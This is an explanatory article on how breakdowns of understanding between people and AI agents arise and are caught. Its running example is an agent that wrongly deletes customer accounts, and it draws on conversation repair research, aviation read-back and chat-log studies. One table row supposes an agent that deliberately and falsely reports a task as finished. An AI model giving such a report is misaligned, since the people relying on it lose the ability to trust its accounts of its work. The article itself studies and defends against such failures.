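# Detecting and responding to breakdowns of understanding between people and AI systems

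## What it means for understanding to break down

A breakdown of understanding between a person and an AI system happens when one of them acts on a wrong idea of what the other means or is doing. Linguists and psychologists have studied such breakdowns between people for decades, and aviation, medicine and automated driving have long dealt with them between people and machines. The problem has become more pressing as companies hand work to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a customer database or an email account. When a chatbot misreads a question, the person can usually tell that the answer is useless, but an agent that misreads an instruction may have changed something before anyone looks.

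Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to "clear out inactive accounts". She means the 400 accounts that customers closed more than two years ago. The agent takes the phrase to mean all 9,000 accounts with no login in the past 90 days and begins deleting them. Both are normal readings of the phrase, and the deletion runs without an error message. Many of the 9,000 accounts belong to customers who simply haven't logged in since the summer.

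### Common ground

The manager and the agent lacked common ground on the word "inactive". Common ground is what two parties both know and know that they share. The company may well have a retention policy that defines an inactive account as one closed for two years, and the agent may have that policy among its files. But if the manager doesn't know whether the agent uses the policy, and the agent has no indication that she means "inactive" in the policy's sense, neither can rely on the other knowing the definition, even if both do.

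Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how people add to their common ground through a two-phase process called grounding. In the presentation phase, one person says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Clark and Brennan say that he had uttered a question in his first turn but had not yet managed to ask it. They also distinguish four states the listener may be in: she didn't notice that he spoke, she noticed but didn't hear the words correctly, she heard the words but didn't understand them, or she understood. Typed text nearly always reaches an AI agent intact, so most of the trouble arises between receiving the words and understanding them.

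According to Clark and Brennan, people in conversation aim at a shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes" rather than perfectly. Clark later shortened this to "well enough for current purposes". Skantze (2007), in *Miscommunication and error handling*, a thesis chapter about computers that hold spoken conversations, lists what raises or lowers this criterion, namely how uncertain the parties are, how serious a misunderstanding would be, and how much effort it takes to check. A travel agent repeats the caller's destination because a ticket to the wrong city is a serious matter, while the caller lets the agent's name pass without comment. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes a man who hates being stood up in public places and so wants strong evidence that his friend has understood the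 arrangement.

By this standard, the manager's wording would have been good enough for a smaller request. If she had asked for a list of inactive accounts, she would have seen 9,000 rows and pointed out the mistake. It was not good enough for a deletion, but she had little reason to notice because the meaning was obvious to her. Clark and Brennan observe that two partners can hold different criteria for understanding, as when a father teaching his five-year-old a game keeps testing the boy long after the boy is satisfied. The manager, like the boy, was satisfied too early. Typed conversation also keeps a written record but removes sight and voice, so she had no puzzled look to alert her.

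Researchers disagree about how much evidence of understanding a listener has to give. Clark and Brennan hold that people look for positive evidence and do not treat the absence of complaint as enough. Skantze objects that a lecturer does not need continuous signs of understanding from every student, and that people send emails without requiring confirmation that anyone has read them. In such cases people only watch for signs of trouble, and the stakes determine which standard applies. That seems right, and it avoids needless confirmation when little is at stake. Clark and Brennan's theory is also hard to apply. Koschmann and LeBaron (2003), in *Reconsidering Common Ground*, ran into difficulties when they applied it to a fragment of interaction recorded during an abdominal operation. The theory sets a standard to aim at but is much less helpful for measuring whether a given conversation has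 met it.

### A definition with a threshold

Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, draws on nine fields of research to arrive at something more exact. A misunderstanding occurs when

d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

Here M is the meaning the speaker intended to communicate, and M̂ ("M-hat") is the meaning the listener reconstructed. The function d measures the difference between them, either as a distance between meanings or as the resulting loss to the task. The threshold τ (tau) is the point at which the difference becomes large enough to matter. When meanings are separate categories with no degrees of difference between them, the test reduces to M ≠ M̂.

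Abbaschian uses the word "misunderstanding" only for differences that reach τ. Here it has its looser everyday sense of any difference between what one party meant and what the other took it to mean. A breakdown of understanding, which is what the formula identifies, is a misunderstanding by either party that is large enough to change what someone does.

In the example, M is "delete these 400 accounts" and M̂ is "delete these 9,000". Closed accounts have no logins, so we can assume that all 400 are among the 9,000. If d counts the accounts that one reading would delete and the other would keep, then d is 8,600. The choice of τ depends on whether the accounts can be restored. If the agent deletes them permanently, wrongly removing one live customer is probably enough to count as a breakdown, so τ is 1. If "clearing out" only hides accounts from a screen and a click restores them, a few dozen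 mistakes might not matter.

Counting accounts is too crude a measure, though. If the agent picks exactly the right 400 accounts but erases them when the manager wanted them archived, the count of mismatched accounts is zero, yet the company has lost records that a tax inspector may ask for. Abbaschian's definition covers this case, because the difference may lie in the requested action as well as in what the words refer to. But the formula registers it only if whoever chooses d has accounted for the harm done by the wrong action. Abbaschian gives no value for d or τ, so someone who knows the task has to supply both.

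In Abbaschian's account, a difference reaches τ when it would lead the listener to act differently from what the speaker sought, or to form a different commitment or conclusion. Tying τ to consequences keeps detection out of the definition. Abbaschian rejects defining a misunderstanding as a difference that goes unrecognised, because the definition would be circular, and a misunderstanding would stop being one as soon as somebody spotted it. Counting only the differences that people notice would be worse still in practice, since the deletion of 9,000 accounts would not become a misunderstanding until the first customer complained.

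The size of a divergence is a poor guide to how noticeable it is. A large divergence may produce glaring inconsistencies, as Abbaschian points out, while a small but consequential one can leave the interaction looking ordinary. Someone might well question 9,000 deletions. If the agent's interpretation had covered 430 accounts, nobody would have questioned it, and 30 customers would have lost their data.

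The formula defines the failure but cannot be used to detect it directly. The agent has the manager's words, some context and its own M̂, but never M. The manager has M but has not seen M̂ when she presses enter. Neither can calculate d, so any working detector has to estimate the gap from indirect signs. It therefore helps to distinguish τ, which concerns how much damage a difference would do, from an operational threshold, which is how unsure a system must be that there is no difference before it stops, asks or hands over.

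### Failures that only look similar

Plenty of other things could go wrong with the same instruction and leave the manager just as annoyed.

| Failure | In the account example | Did the meaning get across? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Inactive" fits both the 400 and the 9,000, and nobody has acted on either reading | Not settled yet |
| Disagreement | The agent identifies the 400 and declines to delete them, citing a legal hold | Yes |
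| Deception | The agent deletes nothing and deliberately reports that it has finished | Yes, and the manager takes the false report exactly as it reads |
| Inability | The agent identifies the 400 but has no permission to delete anything | Yes |
| Misconception | The agent looks for accounts closed over two years ago, but the closing dates in its records are wrong | Yes |

Abbaschian excludes the first three. Ambiguity is a property of a message, and it leads to a misunderstanding only when the listener picks the wrong reading. In a disagreement, the listener has understood the message and rejected it. Skantze makes the same point with the example of a man who turns down a trip to the cinema because he has already seen the film, where the two people have communicated perfectly well. Deception succeeds when the listener takes a false message as the speaker intended, so Abbaschian counts it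 only when the listener also misreads the deceptive intent. The term misconception comes from *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings* (Hirst, McRoy and colleagues, 1994), where it means an error in what a participant knew beforehand.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. An agent that lacks permission needs to get it, and asking the manager what she meant by "inactive" would waste her time. If the dates are wrong, the agent needs better data. A question about meaning helps only with ambiguity and the misunderstanding it can cause.

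### Who notices

Hirst and colleagues also distinguish misunderstanding from not understanding, and this distinction is the more important one for detection. A listener who does not understand has found either no complete interpretation or several with no way to choose between them, and is aware of the problem. A listener who misunderstands has found an interpretation that seems complete and correct, and at first notices nothing wrong. Skantze adds that misunderstanding resembles correct understanding in this respect, since in both cases the listener settles on an interpretation and carries on.

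An agent that finds both senses of "inactive", with neither clearly more likely, does not understand which one is meant. It can send a clarification request, a question to the person before it continues the task. An agent that settles on the 90-day sense sees no reason to ask. Which of these happens depends partly on the system's design. A developer who builds an agent to always act on the likeliest reading turns every case of not understanding into either a lucky guess or a misunderstanding, and loses the chance to catch the cases that were easiest to catch.

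Either party may catch a misunderstanding. Sometimes the listener does, because a later remark makes sense only if an earlier one meant something else. If the manager adds "there should be about 400 of them", a well-built agent would reconsider how it interpreted "inactive". In other cases the speaker catches it, because the response would make sense only if she had said something different. The manager opens a progress report, reads "8,112 of 9,000 accounts deleted", and realizes how the agent interpreted her request.

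Only the user knows what she meant, but she can't catch a misreading until it shows in something the agent says or does. In face-to-face talk, a misreading often shows in the very next reply, and people can point it out and fix it in a few words, a process called repair. An agent that goes straight to work may show no sign of a misreading until it has already done damage.

Abbaschian sorts misunderstandings into three states. The misunderstanding is undetected while the deletion runs and nobody has looked. It is detected but unresolved if the manager writes "stop, not those" and the agent drops the current batch but keeps its 90-day rule and starts on the next one. It is resolved when both are working from the 400. Resolving the misunderstanding does not undo the deletion, and without a backup the 8,112 accounts are still gone. The undetected state is the hardest to study because the best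 evidence of misunderstanding comes from people correcting each other, and a silent failure, which neither party remarks on when it happens, produces no correction.

### Two directions

So far the agent has misread the person, but the formula works just as well with M on the machine's side and M̂ on the person's. Say the agent is more careful this time. It draws up a list, writes "Inactive accounts ready for removal" and waits for approval. The manager thinks the job is done and tells the company's lawyer that the old records no longer exist. The agent has not touched any accounts, so the breakdown lies wholly in what she believes and then does. We can say this without settling whether an AI system has intentions. Abbaschian asks for observable evidence of intended meaning even for people, such as a later correction or action or the structure of the task, and the agent's log and its wait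 for approval are evidence of that kind. Pilots and drivers face a similar problem called mode confusion, a wrong belief about which mode an automated system is in.

A poor understanding of a machine can cause problems even when it doesn't lead people to false conclusions. Miller and colleagues (2017) warn in *Logics of Common Ground* that giving agents autonomy to reduce people's workload may instead increase it, as people try to work out why the agents are behaving as they are.

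A misunderstanding in one direction can also cause one in the other. After deleting 9,000 accounts, the agent reports "Inactive accounts cleared". The report repeats the manager's own phrase, so she assumes the agent did what she meant. Abbaschian describes a longer, invented sequence in which a head of state tells an AI assistant to prepare correspondence to a defence ministry, without specifying whether the aim is to prepare or to act. The assistant chooses the more consequential reading. The ministry's own assistant interprets the letter as a directive, though it could equally have been a query, and the minister reads a summary with no hedges in it and infers that the matter is urgent. Abbaschian analyses only a single link between two parties, not how errors compound along a chain. Still, each misreading in the scenario is a common one, and no step gives anyone an occasion to correct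 the step before.

### What "fail-safe" means

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it will go wrong at some point but does so harmlessly, whereas in everyday speech a fail-safe plan is one that cannot go wrong. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines railway equipment as fail-safe if it can enter or remain in a safe state when a failure occurs. *Fail-safe Systems*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, traces the idea to late nineteenth-century railway signalling, where a broken wire or failed relay would make the signal show "stop". It distinguishes fail-safe design from redundancy, which adds backup components but does not guarantee a safe outcome when something fails.

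The US signalling rules, *Rules, Standards, and Instructions* (1968), in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), still require the old design for nearly all circuits that affect train safety. Under this closed circuit principle, current flows while all is well, and any interruption puts the equipment into its most restrictive condition. A track circuit sends that current through the rails themselves. If a rail breaks, the relay that controls the signal loses its current and falls into the stop position, even if nobody has noticed the break. A train on the track has the same effect because its wheels and axles give the current a shortcut that bypasses the relay.

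According to a note in Electropedia's general entry, *fail-safe* (2015), the safe conditions should be defined for each application. The American train-control rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems*, describe a safe state as one that cannot cause death, injury or damage to property or the environment when the system fails. Safety often requires giving up some function, and Electropedia's *safe fall-back state* (2017) covers safe states that equipment reaches this way. For the account agent, a reasonable safe state is to delete nothing more, keep the list and the log, and go on answering questions. Halting is not always safe, because an agent that stops halfway through moving accounts from one database to another could leave customers in neither.

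A misunderstanding, however, interrupts no current, because the agent deleting the wrong 8,600 accounts is working normally. Even on the railway, the principle covers only faults that cut the circuit. Where railways know that rust, sand or grease keeps trains from diverting the current, the same American rules require other precautions. The closest an agent can come to a closed circuit is to delete the accounts only after a positive sign of agreement, such as the manager's approval of the list, so that it leaves them alone if she doesn't answer. This fails too if she approves the list without reading it.

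A fail-safe response to a misunderstanding therefore has to start by detecting it. The five steps are detect, decide, signal, fall back and resume. The agent detects a mismatch when it compares the 9,000 accounts it has selected for deletion with the few hundred that earlier clear-outs removed. It decides that it is too unsure to make a deletion that no one can undo. It signals the problem by telling the manager which accounts it has selected and by what rule. She is in a meeting and doesn't answer, so it falls back to the safe state and leaves every account in place. An hour later she replies that she meant only the closed accounts, and the agent resumes with those 400.

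## How people check that they understood each other

People often catch misunderstandings in conversation, mostly without planning to. Someone suggests Tuesday, the other person asks "the 14th?", and the first says "no, the 21st". Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk in fine detail, have researched this kind of repair since the 1970s. Pilots and air traffic controllers have turned the same habit into a compulsory procedure, and hospitals have borrowed parts of it. An AI agent about to delete 9,000 accounts needs a similar check, but a careless copy of the human version would not work.

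### Repair in ordinary talk

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) distinguishes who points out a problem from who fixes it. Often the speaker does both, as in "this year, I mean this quarter". Sometimes a speaker gets stuck on a name and the listener supplies it. Occasionally the listener does both, as when one person says "playing around" and the other replaces it with "fooling around". But when a listener points out a problem, the speaker usually fixes it. In one recording, Ken asks whether Al is here today and Dan says "Yeah". After two seconds of silence, Roger says "He is?", and Dan changes his answer to "Well he was".

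Listeners often hold back from correcting a speaker even when they know the answer. Three children are playing tag, and Steven counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan lets him finish and then asks "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" He repeats his mistake. Nancy then asks "Eleven?" and he says "Seven". Either girl could have told him the right number, but both repeated the wrong one and let him correct it.

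The chances to start a repair come in a fixed order. The speaker can correct herself during the sentence or in the short gap after it. The listener has the next turn, but often waits a moment longer than necessary, which gives the speaker another chance to correct herself. The speaker then has the third turn. Schegloff and colleagues found that nearly all repairs start within these three turns. They describe the preference for self-correction as a feature of how talk is organised and make no claim about people's motives. An AI system has a practical reason to follow the same preference, because correcting a user's instruction without asking is another guess at what the user meant.

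The third turn of an exchange matters most for misunderstandings, because it is the speaker's first chance to correct one once the reply shows that she was misread. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, gives an example from a civil defence headquarters. A press officer, Annie, asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. "Most of 'em", he replies, and starts pointing, saying "This, this". Annie answers that she doesn't mean the shelters, she means the roads. He thought he understood her question, so he had no reason to query it, and she had no reason to add anything until he pointed at the wrong things. Schegloff calls repair in the third turn "the last structurally provided defense of intersubjectivity", where intersubjectivity means the shared grasp of what is going on.

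The defence works only if the reply shows how the listener understood the speaker. If the engineer had said "OK, I'll sort that out", Annie would have left satisfied without learning whether the engineer had understood her. Even a revealing reply does not always help because, as Schegloff notes, speakers sometimes fail to see how anyone could have taken their words differently.

Listeners start repairs often. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied 48.5 hours of informal conversation between family and friends in twelve languages, one of them a sign language. They counted 2,053 repairs started by listeners, about one every 1.4 minutes. The count includes trouble with hearing as well as with meaning. It leaves out speakers' corrections of themselves and third-turn corrections like Annie's, so the total rate of repair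 must be higher.

In every language, listeners relied on the same kinds of request. The vaguest is "Huh?", which leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong. With "Who?", the listener points to one part of the message. With the most specific kind, such as "She had a boy?", the listener offers an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. People used the most specific request they could manage, and used "Huh?" mainly when there was noise or overlapping talk, or when they were busy with something else. The specific kind is longer (13 characters on average, against under 4 for the vague kind) but saves the speaker effort, because a "yeah" is often enough. AI agents should follow the same principle when they ask for clarification. "Do you mean the ones with no login for 90 days?" is a better question than "Could you clarify?", which leaves the manager to guess what was unclear.

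These checks work less well in writing. In its subtitle, *Conversational repairs on Reddit* describes repairs on the discussion site as "widely initiated but often uncompleted". People are also less likely to start a repair when they know the other party is artificial, according to research that Abbaschian cites. A system that waits for users to object will therefore miss many of its misunderstandings.

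### Read-back and hear-back

Air traffic control does not wait for anyone to notice trouble. A pilot who feels sure of an instruction still has to repeat its key parts, so the controller always gets something to check. The exchange has four steps:

1. **Instruction.** The controller tells the pilot to change radio frequency: "Aircraft 123, contact Kansas City Center on 125.46".
2. **Read-back.** The pilot repeats it: "twenty-five forty-six, Aircraft 123". The leading 1 can go because all these frequencies begin with it, which both parties know.
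3. **Hear-back.** The controller listens and compares the reply with the instruction.
4. **Correction.** If the two differ, the controller says so and the pilot reads back again. If they match, the controller usually just moves on.

In the last step of the read-back procedure, the controller's silence counts as agreement. The pilot cannot tell whether a silent controller has checked the read-back or was distracted. The procedure is therefore not fail-safe in the way a railway track circuit is, which reports the track as occupied if it loses power. A spoken "correct" would help, but that message can also be lost, and no number of confirmations makes both sides certain.

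A read-back error occurs when a pilot repeats a controller's instruction incorrectly, and a hear-back error occurs when the controller fails to catch the mistake. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers 48 hours of recordings from controllers handling arrivals and departures around eight American cities. It reports 81 read-back errors in 9,409 clearances, just under 1%. Controllers missed 32 of these errors, or 40%. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of recordings from the Kansas City centre, which handles aircraft between airports. Pilots read back nine of 1,169 instructions incorrectly (0.77%), and controllers missed two of the nine errors. Cardosi had found a rate of 0.76% in similar airspace in 1993. *Lessons Learned in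 ATCO2* (2023), which describes a large collection of air traffic recordings, cites earlier research with higher estimates, from one error per hundred communications to one per sixteen.

Pilots rarely read an instruction back wrongly, but when they do, controllers can miss the mistake quite often. In the recordings, controllers were worst at catching errors in headings, missing 16 of 29, but they missed only 3 of the 14 errors in altitudes. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers catch errors in altitudes and frequencies better because they routinely assign the same ones, so a wrong one stands out.

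Pilots were more likely to make errors when reading back long clearances than short ones. Clearances with four or more pieces of information made up 26% of the read-backs but 51% of the errors. The error rate didn't rise steadily with length. It was 3.6% for five pieces and 0.7% for six, though the six-piece group had only two errors.

People can also miss errors in a readback because they hear what they expect to hear. One controller told a pilot to reduce speed to 230 and gave him a new frequency. The pilot read back 230 as a heading and asked for the speed. The controller repeated the instruction, the pilot again read back "two thirty on the heading", and nobody corrected it in the rest of the recording. Having a check can also make people more willing to guess. Cardosi and colleagues also describe pilots who are unsure of a clearance and read back what they think they heard, hoping the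 controller will catch any mistake.

The procedure covers only what the pilot repeats, and pilots fully read back just 60% of the messages. A correct read-back doesn't guarantee a correct action either. One pilot read back the right frequency but dialled the wrong one, and had to call again to ask for the frequency.

### Automatic checking

Since controllers miss some errors, researchers have tried having a computer do the hear-back as well. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a small trained classifier with a language model that receives a few worked examples alongside each case. In a test on 1,140 pairs of messages from Chinese air traffic, the system had to label each pair as a correct, incorrect, incomplete or non-standard read-back, or as not a read-back. It was right 91% of the time, compared with about 26% for two methods based on fixed rules. The more informative comparison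 is with the small classifier alone, which was right 87% of the time.

These figures are a poor guide to how the system would perform in a control room. Real errors are too rare to collect in quantity, so the researchers made faulty read-backs by altering correct ones. Faulty read-backs made up about 44% of the test, but their share in real traffic is nearer 1%. In 10,000 read-backs containing 80 errors, a detector that catches 91% of errors and wrongly flags 9% of correct read-backs would raise about 73 real alarms and 893 false ones, so controllers would soon start to ignore it.

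Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, built a harder test in which language models judged whether 1,000 constructed read-backs were correct. Without extra training, the models judged 71 to 79% of them correctly. That is little better than the 70% a program would score by rejecting every read-back, since 700 contained an error. After fine-tuning on similar examples, three small models reached 93 to 95%. None of the models tested was among the strongest of 2026, so better scores are probably already possible, but Chang and colleagues warn against using any of the models they tested in real operations without further validation.

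Their most useful finding for AI agents is that the models were good at spotting a wrong number or a wrong aircraft but weaker at spotting a missing condition. "Climb to FL350 after RIVER" and "climb to FL350" share most of their words, but they permit the climb at different times. The manager's instruction was vulnerable to the same error. She wanted "delete the accounts, if the customer closed them more than two years ago", and the agent's version was dangerous only because it lacked that condition.

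Another option is to train people to listen better. *A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (2023) describes a simulated pilot that can make deliberate mistakes, such as replying "turning left" when told to turn right, so that trainees practise catching them.

### Tenerife, 1977

Sometimes the read-back is accurate and the misunderstanding is about something else. On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s were preparing to leave Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife in fog. A KLM aircraft stood at one end of the runway, ready to take off, while a Pan Am aircraft taxied towards it along the same runway. The crews could not see each other, and the controller could not see either aircraft.

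The controller gave KLM its route clearance, which tells a crew where to fly once airborne but does not permit take-off. The clearance included the phrase "right turn after take-off". The Dutch first officer read the route back and added "we are now at take-off" while his captain was already starting the take-off run. The controller understood this to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting. He answered "OK" and, after a pause, told the crew to stand by for take-off until he called them. While he was giving that instruction, the Pan Am crew radioed on the same frequency that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered with each other, and the KLM crew clearly heard only the "OK", followed by a whistle lasting nearly four seconds.

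A few seconds later the KLM flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was off the runway. The captain said emphatically that it was. The two aircraft collided, and 583 people died, more than in any other aviation accident.

The Spanish investigators named the captain's decision to take off without clearance as the fundamental cause, while the Dutch authorities put more weight on the misunderstanding between cockpit and tower. On either view, read-back partly worked, because the controller heard something odd and responded. But his reply opened with a word of agreement and put the correction after it, so losing the second half reversed the message. A reply that means "stop" ought to begin with that word. Blocked transmissions still occur. In the Kansas City recordings, Lennertz and colleagues found that other transmissions wholly or partly blocked almost 2% of the messages.

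The Spanish report recommended standard, unequivocal language and asked controllers to leave the word "take-off" out of route clearances. International rules now reserve the word for giving or cancelling permission to take off, and pilots and controllers say "departure" in every other case. Other wording can still cause similar confusion. Deng and colleagues write that in the 2024 runway collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport, a message about the order of departures came across as permission to enter the runway.

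### Avianca 52, 1990

On 25 January 1990, Avianca flight 52 from Colombia reached the New York area in bad weather, and controllers held it in the air for an hour and 17 minutes in total. As its fuel ran down, the crew told controllers they needed "priority" and could hold for only about five more minutes. They never said "emergency", which would have obliged controllers to put them ahead of everyone else.

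The aircraft missed its first approach to Kennedy airport. The captain told the first officer to say that they had an emergency. The first officer radioed that they would try again and added "we're running out of fuel". The captain asked whether he had told the controllers, and the first officer said he had. A controller proposed a path that would take the aircraft about fifteen miles out before turning back, and asked whether that was fine for their fuel. The first officer replied, "I guess so". The engines stopped, and the aircraft crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board.

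Everybody heard the words here, but the crew and the controllers attached different degrees of urgency to "priority". A controller could have read back "you need priority" perfectly, and it would have changed nothing. The captain's check failed in the same way. He asked whether the first officer had passed on the message, but a yes did not establish what the first officer had said. If he had asked for the exact words, he would have learned that "emergency" was not among them.

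The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, blamed the crew for failing to manage their fuel and to report an emergency. It listed the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. In 2012 the International Civil Aviation Organization introduced two fixed phrases. "Minimum fuel" means the aircraft is committed to one airport and further delay could leave it with less than its planned final reserve. The crew declare an emergency with "Mayday mayday mayday fuel" when they expect to land with less than that reserve.

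### Teach-back and challenge phrases in medicine

Doctors have a harder problem than controllers, because patients don't share their vocabulary. A patient can repeat "take this twice daily with food" word for word and go home believing they should take both tablets with dinner. Asking "Is that clear?" wouldn't catch the mistake either, because the patient thinks they understood. In teach-back, the clinician asks patients to explain in their own words what they are going to do, and explains again if the answer is wrong.

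Hospital staff also use read-back with each other. Checklists for handing over patients at the end of a shift serve a related purpose, but they concern the transfer of control.

Graded challenge phrases are meant for people in the position of the KLM flight engineer, who suspected something was wrong, asked once, got a confident answer from a senior captain and said no more. Many hospitals teach staff to use a stronger phrase each time the listener dismisses their concern, moving from "I'm concerned" to "I'm uncomfortable" to "this is a safety issue". Colleagues learn that the last phrase means they should stop and discuss the problem.

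People who know the phrases may still hesitate to use them with someone senior who sounds sure. An AI agent has no career to protect, so its developers can require it to use the stronger phrase when the weaker one fails.

### What a read-back to the manager should contain

To check that they understood a request, the receiver should restate its meaning in different words, preferably in terms of what is about to happen. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to clear out inactive accounts, and it replies, "You'd like me to clear out inactive accounts. Shall I go ahead?" She will say yes because those are her own words, but this shows only that the agent received her sentence. If the agent writes "I will permanently delete 9,000 accounts that have had no login in the past 90 days", she can spot a wrong number or rule, and she can correct the action if she wanted the accounts archived.

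Exact repetition suits aviation, where pilots repeat the controller's numbers. "Flight level 250" means the same to everyone on the frequency, so the most likely failure is mishearing, which repetition can reveal. Typed instructions are more likely to be misinterpreted, as "priority" was, which repeating the words does not test for.

Restating a plan can also introduce errors. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, describes a programming session in which the user planned to return to a framework later but needed to get away from it for the day. The language model answered "Got it. That's the right call today" and listed returning to the framework later among the things to give up. The restatement reversed half the plan while sounding like agreement. Bensen showed the exchange to models from ten families, and none identified the reversal without help. This is a single exchange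 from Bensen's own work, judged only by Bensen, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it suggests caution about letting another model approve the read-back on the manager's behalf.

The sender must therefore check, but even trained controllers with a legal duty to listen missed 40% of the errors in one set of recordings. A manager between meetings will probably do no better. The agent can help her by putting the number and the irreversible action first and leaving out anything she doesn't need, since errors are easier to miss in long messages. It could also ask how many accounts she expects before it shows its own figure. If she types "about 400", the agent can compare that with 9,000, so the check doesn't depend on how carefully she reads.

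Finally, a reserved word should have one meaning. The agent might use "delete" only for erasure that nobody can undo, use "archive" for anything recoverable, and never use "cleared" in its reports. The agent has to be mainly responsible for using these words consistently, because pilots train for years in their phraseology and the manager has had no training. If she writes "clear out", the agent should translate the phrase into one of its reserved words and show her the result. She can still misread "delete" if nobody has told her what the agent means by it, so the message should add "this cannot be undone".

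In a milder version of the mistake, the agent's interpretation covers 430 accounts, and the count alone would not protect the 30 customers wrongly included. The manager expects about 400, sees 430 and approves. To catch the error, she also needs to see the agent's rule, such as "closed more than 18 months ago", and remember that the policy says two years.

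## Signs of trouble in the conversation itself

If the manager approves a list with the wrong rule in it, the next evidence of the misunderstanding is her reaction to the agent's reply. She may write "no, only the closed ones", ask a puzzled question, or close the window. An AI system can check for these reactions as they happen, and a company can search its stored conversations for them afterwards. They are easy to collect because they are already in the transcript. But most of them appear only when the user notices a problem, and studies of chat logs suggest that users often don't.

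### What users do when they notice

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) adapts categories from conversation analysis to label chats with language models. A user's message is a repair if it directly corrects a misreading, a reformulation if it puts the same request in other words, and a restart if it opens a new session by correcting or rewording an instruction from the past 30 minutes. All three show that the user has noticed a problem, whereas a question about what the assistant meant shows only that she is unsure. A user may also leave without replying, which gives a classifier no message to label.

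| What the user does | In the account example | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects | "No, I meant the closed accounts" | She has changed her mind |
| Rephrases | "Remove the people who are no longer customers" | She is adding a detail she forgot |
| Restarts | Types the same request into a new chat | She closed the first window by accident |
| Asks what was meant | "What do you count as inactive?" | She is checking before she approves |
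| Leaves | Closes the window after the agent's report | She has what she needed |

Shaikh and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify every message in thousands of conversations, using a prompt that contained their definitions. Three of the researchers also labelled ten conversations from each dataset by hand. After a round of discussion, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Against their final labels, the model had an average F1 score of 0.75. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly with the share of relevant messages the model found. The counts below are therefore estimates. The researchers had most trouble separating clarification questions from ordinary follow-ups, since a message such as "how many of those are inactive?" could be either.

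Researchers labelled three collections of English conversations: WildChat, where people let their chats with OpenAI's models be published in exchange for free access; logs from Bing Chat, a commercial service; and MultiWOZ, where a person plays the assistant. Users of the AI assistants repaired a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns and reformulated what they had said in 5%, compared with 3% and 4% in MultiWOZ. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions were restarts.

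The AI assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while their users did so in 6%. The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also asked in only 2% of their turns, but their users seldom had to correct them, so a low rate of asking is not in itself a sign of failure. Users of the AI assistants had more trouble to clear up afterwards. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, which vary enough between the collections that Shaikh and colleagues caution against direct comparison.

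Instead of asking, the AI assistants gave more than the user had requested in 45% of their turns, which Shaikh and colleagues treat as an inefficient way to handle ambiguity. An assistant that isn't sure whether someone wants a story or a plan for one can write both, but an agent that isn't sure whether to delete the 400 accounts or the 9,000 can't do both and let the manager choose.

Corrective turns, in which a user repairs, reformulates or restarts a request, also tend to come in runs. On WildChat, the chance that a user's turn was corrective was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 right after another corrective turn. On Bing Chat, the figures were 0.08 and 0.32. This doesn't prove that one failure causes the next, since a vague user or an impossible request would also produce several corrections in a row. Either way, an agent has good reason to check its next step more carefully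 after a correction.

### Predicting trouble from the first message

A user's correction comes after the assistant has responded, which is too late if the assistant has already deleted something. Shaikh and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict trouble from the user's message alone. They inserted a marker after each user message in the labelled WildChat conversations, showing whether the user's next message would correct something, ask for clarification or build on the answer. They fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the marked text. Because the marker came before the assistant's reply, the model had to learn which requests lead to trouble whatever the assistant says. Given a new message, it returns a probability for each marker.

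The forecaster achieved a ROC AUC of 0.61. This is roughly the chance that it ranks a message that led to a given reaction above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples but not trained for the task, scored 0.51. The forecaster does better than guessing, but 0.61 is too weak to justify interrupting a user on its own, especially since most messages lead to no trouble and there would be many false alarms.

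It does better at the extremes. Shaikh and colleagues used it to build RIFTS, a set of 1,740 WildChat prompts where it was most confident and had turned out to be right. One prompt is "I need to remove a heart", and others are pasted code with no question. An assistant scores a point for asking for clarification when the user is likely to run into trouble, following up when the user is likely to want more, and otherwise just answering. Models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right 96% of the time when a plain answer was enough and 2% of the time otherwise.

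When the forecaster could add an instruction to ask a question or follow up, Llama 3.1 8B rose to 54%. The gain would be smaller on ordinary traffic, because forecasters of the same kind chose the test prompts and picked the ones they found easiest. An earlier telephone call-routing system took a similar approach, using predictions of trouble to transfer callers to a human operator before they gave up.

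### Failures that nobody mentions

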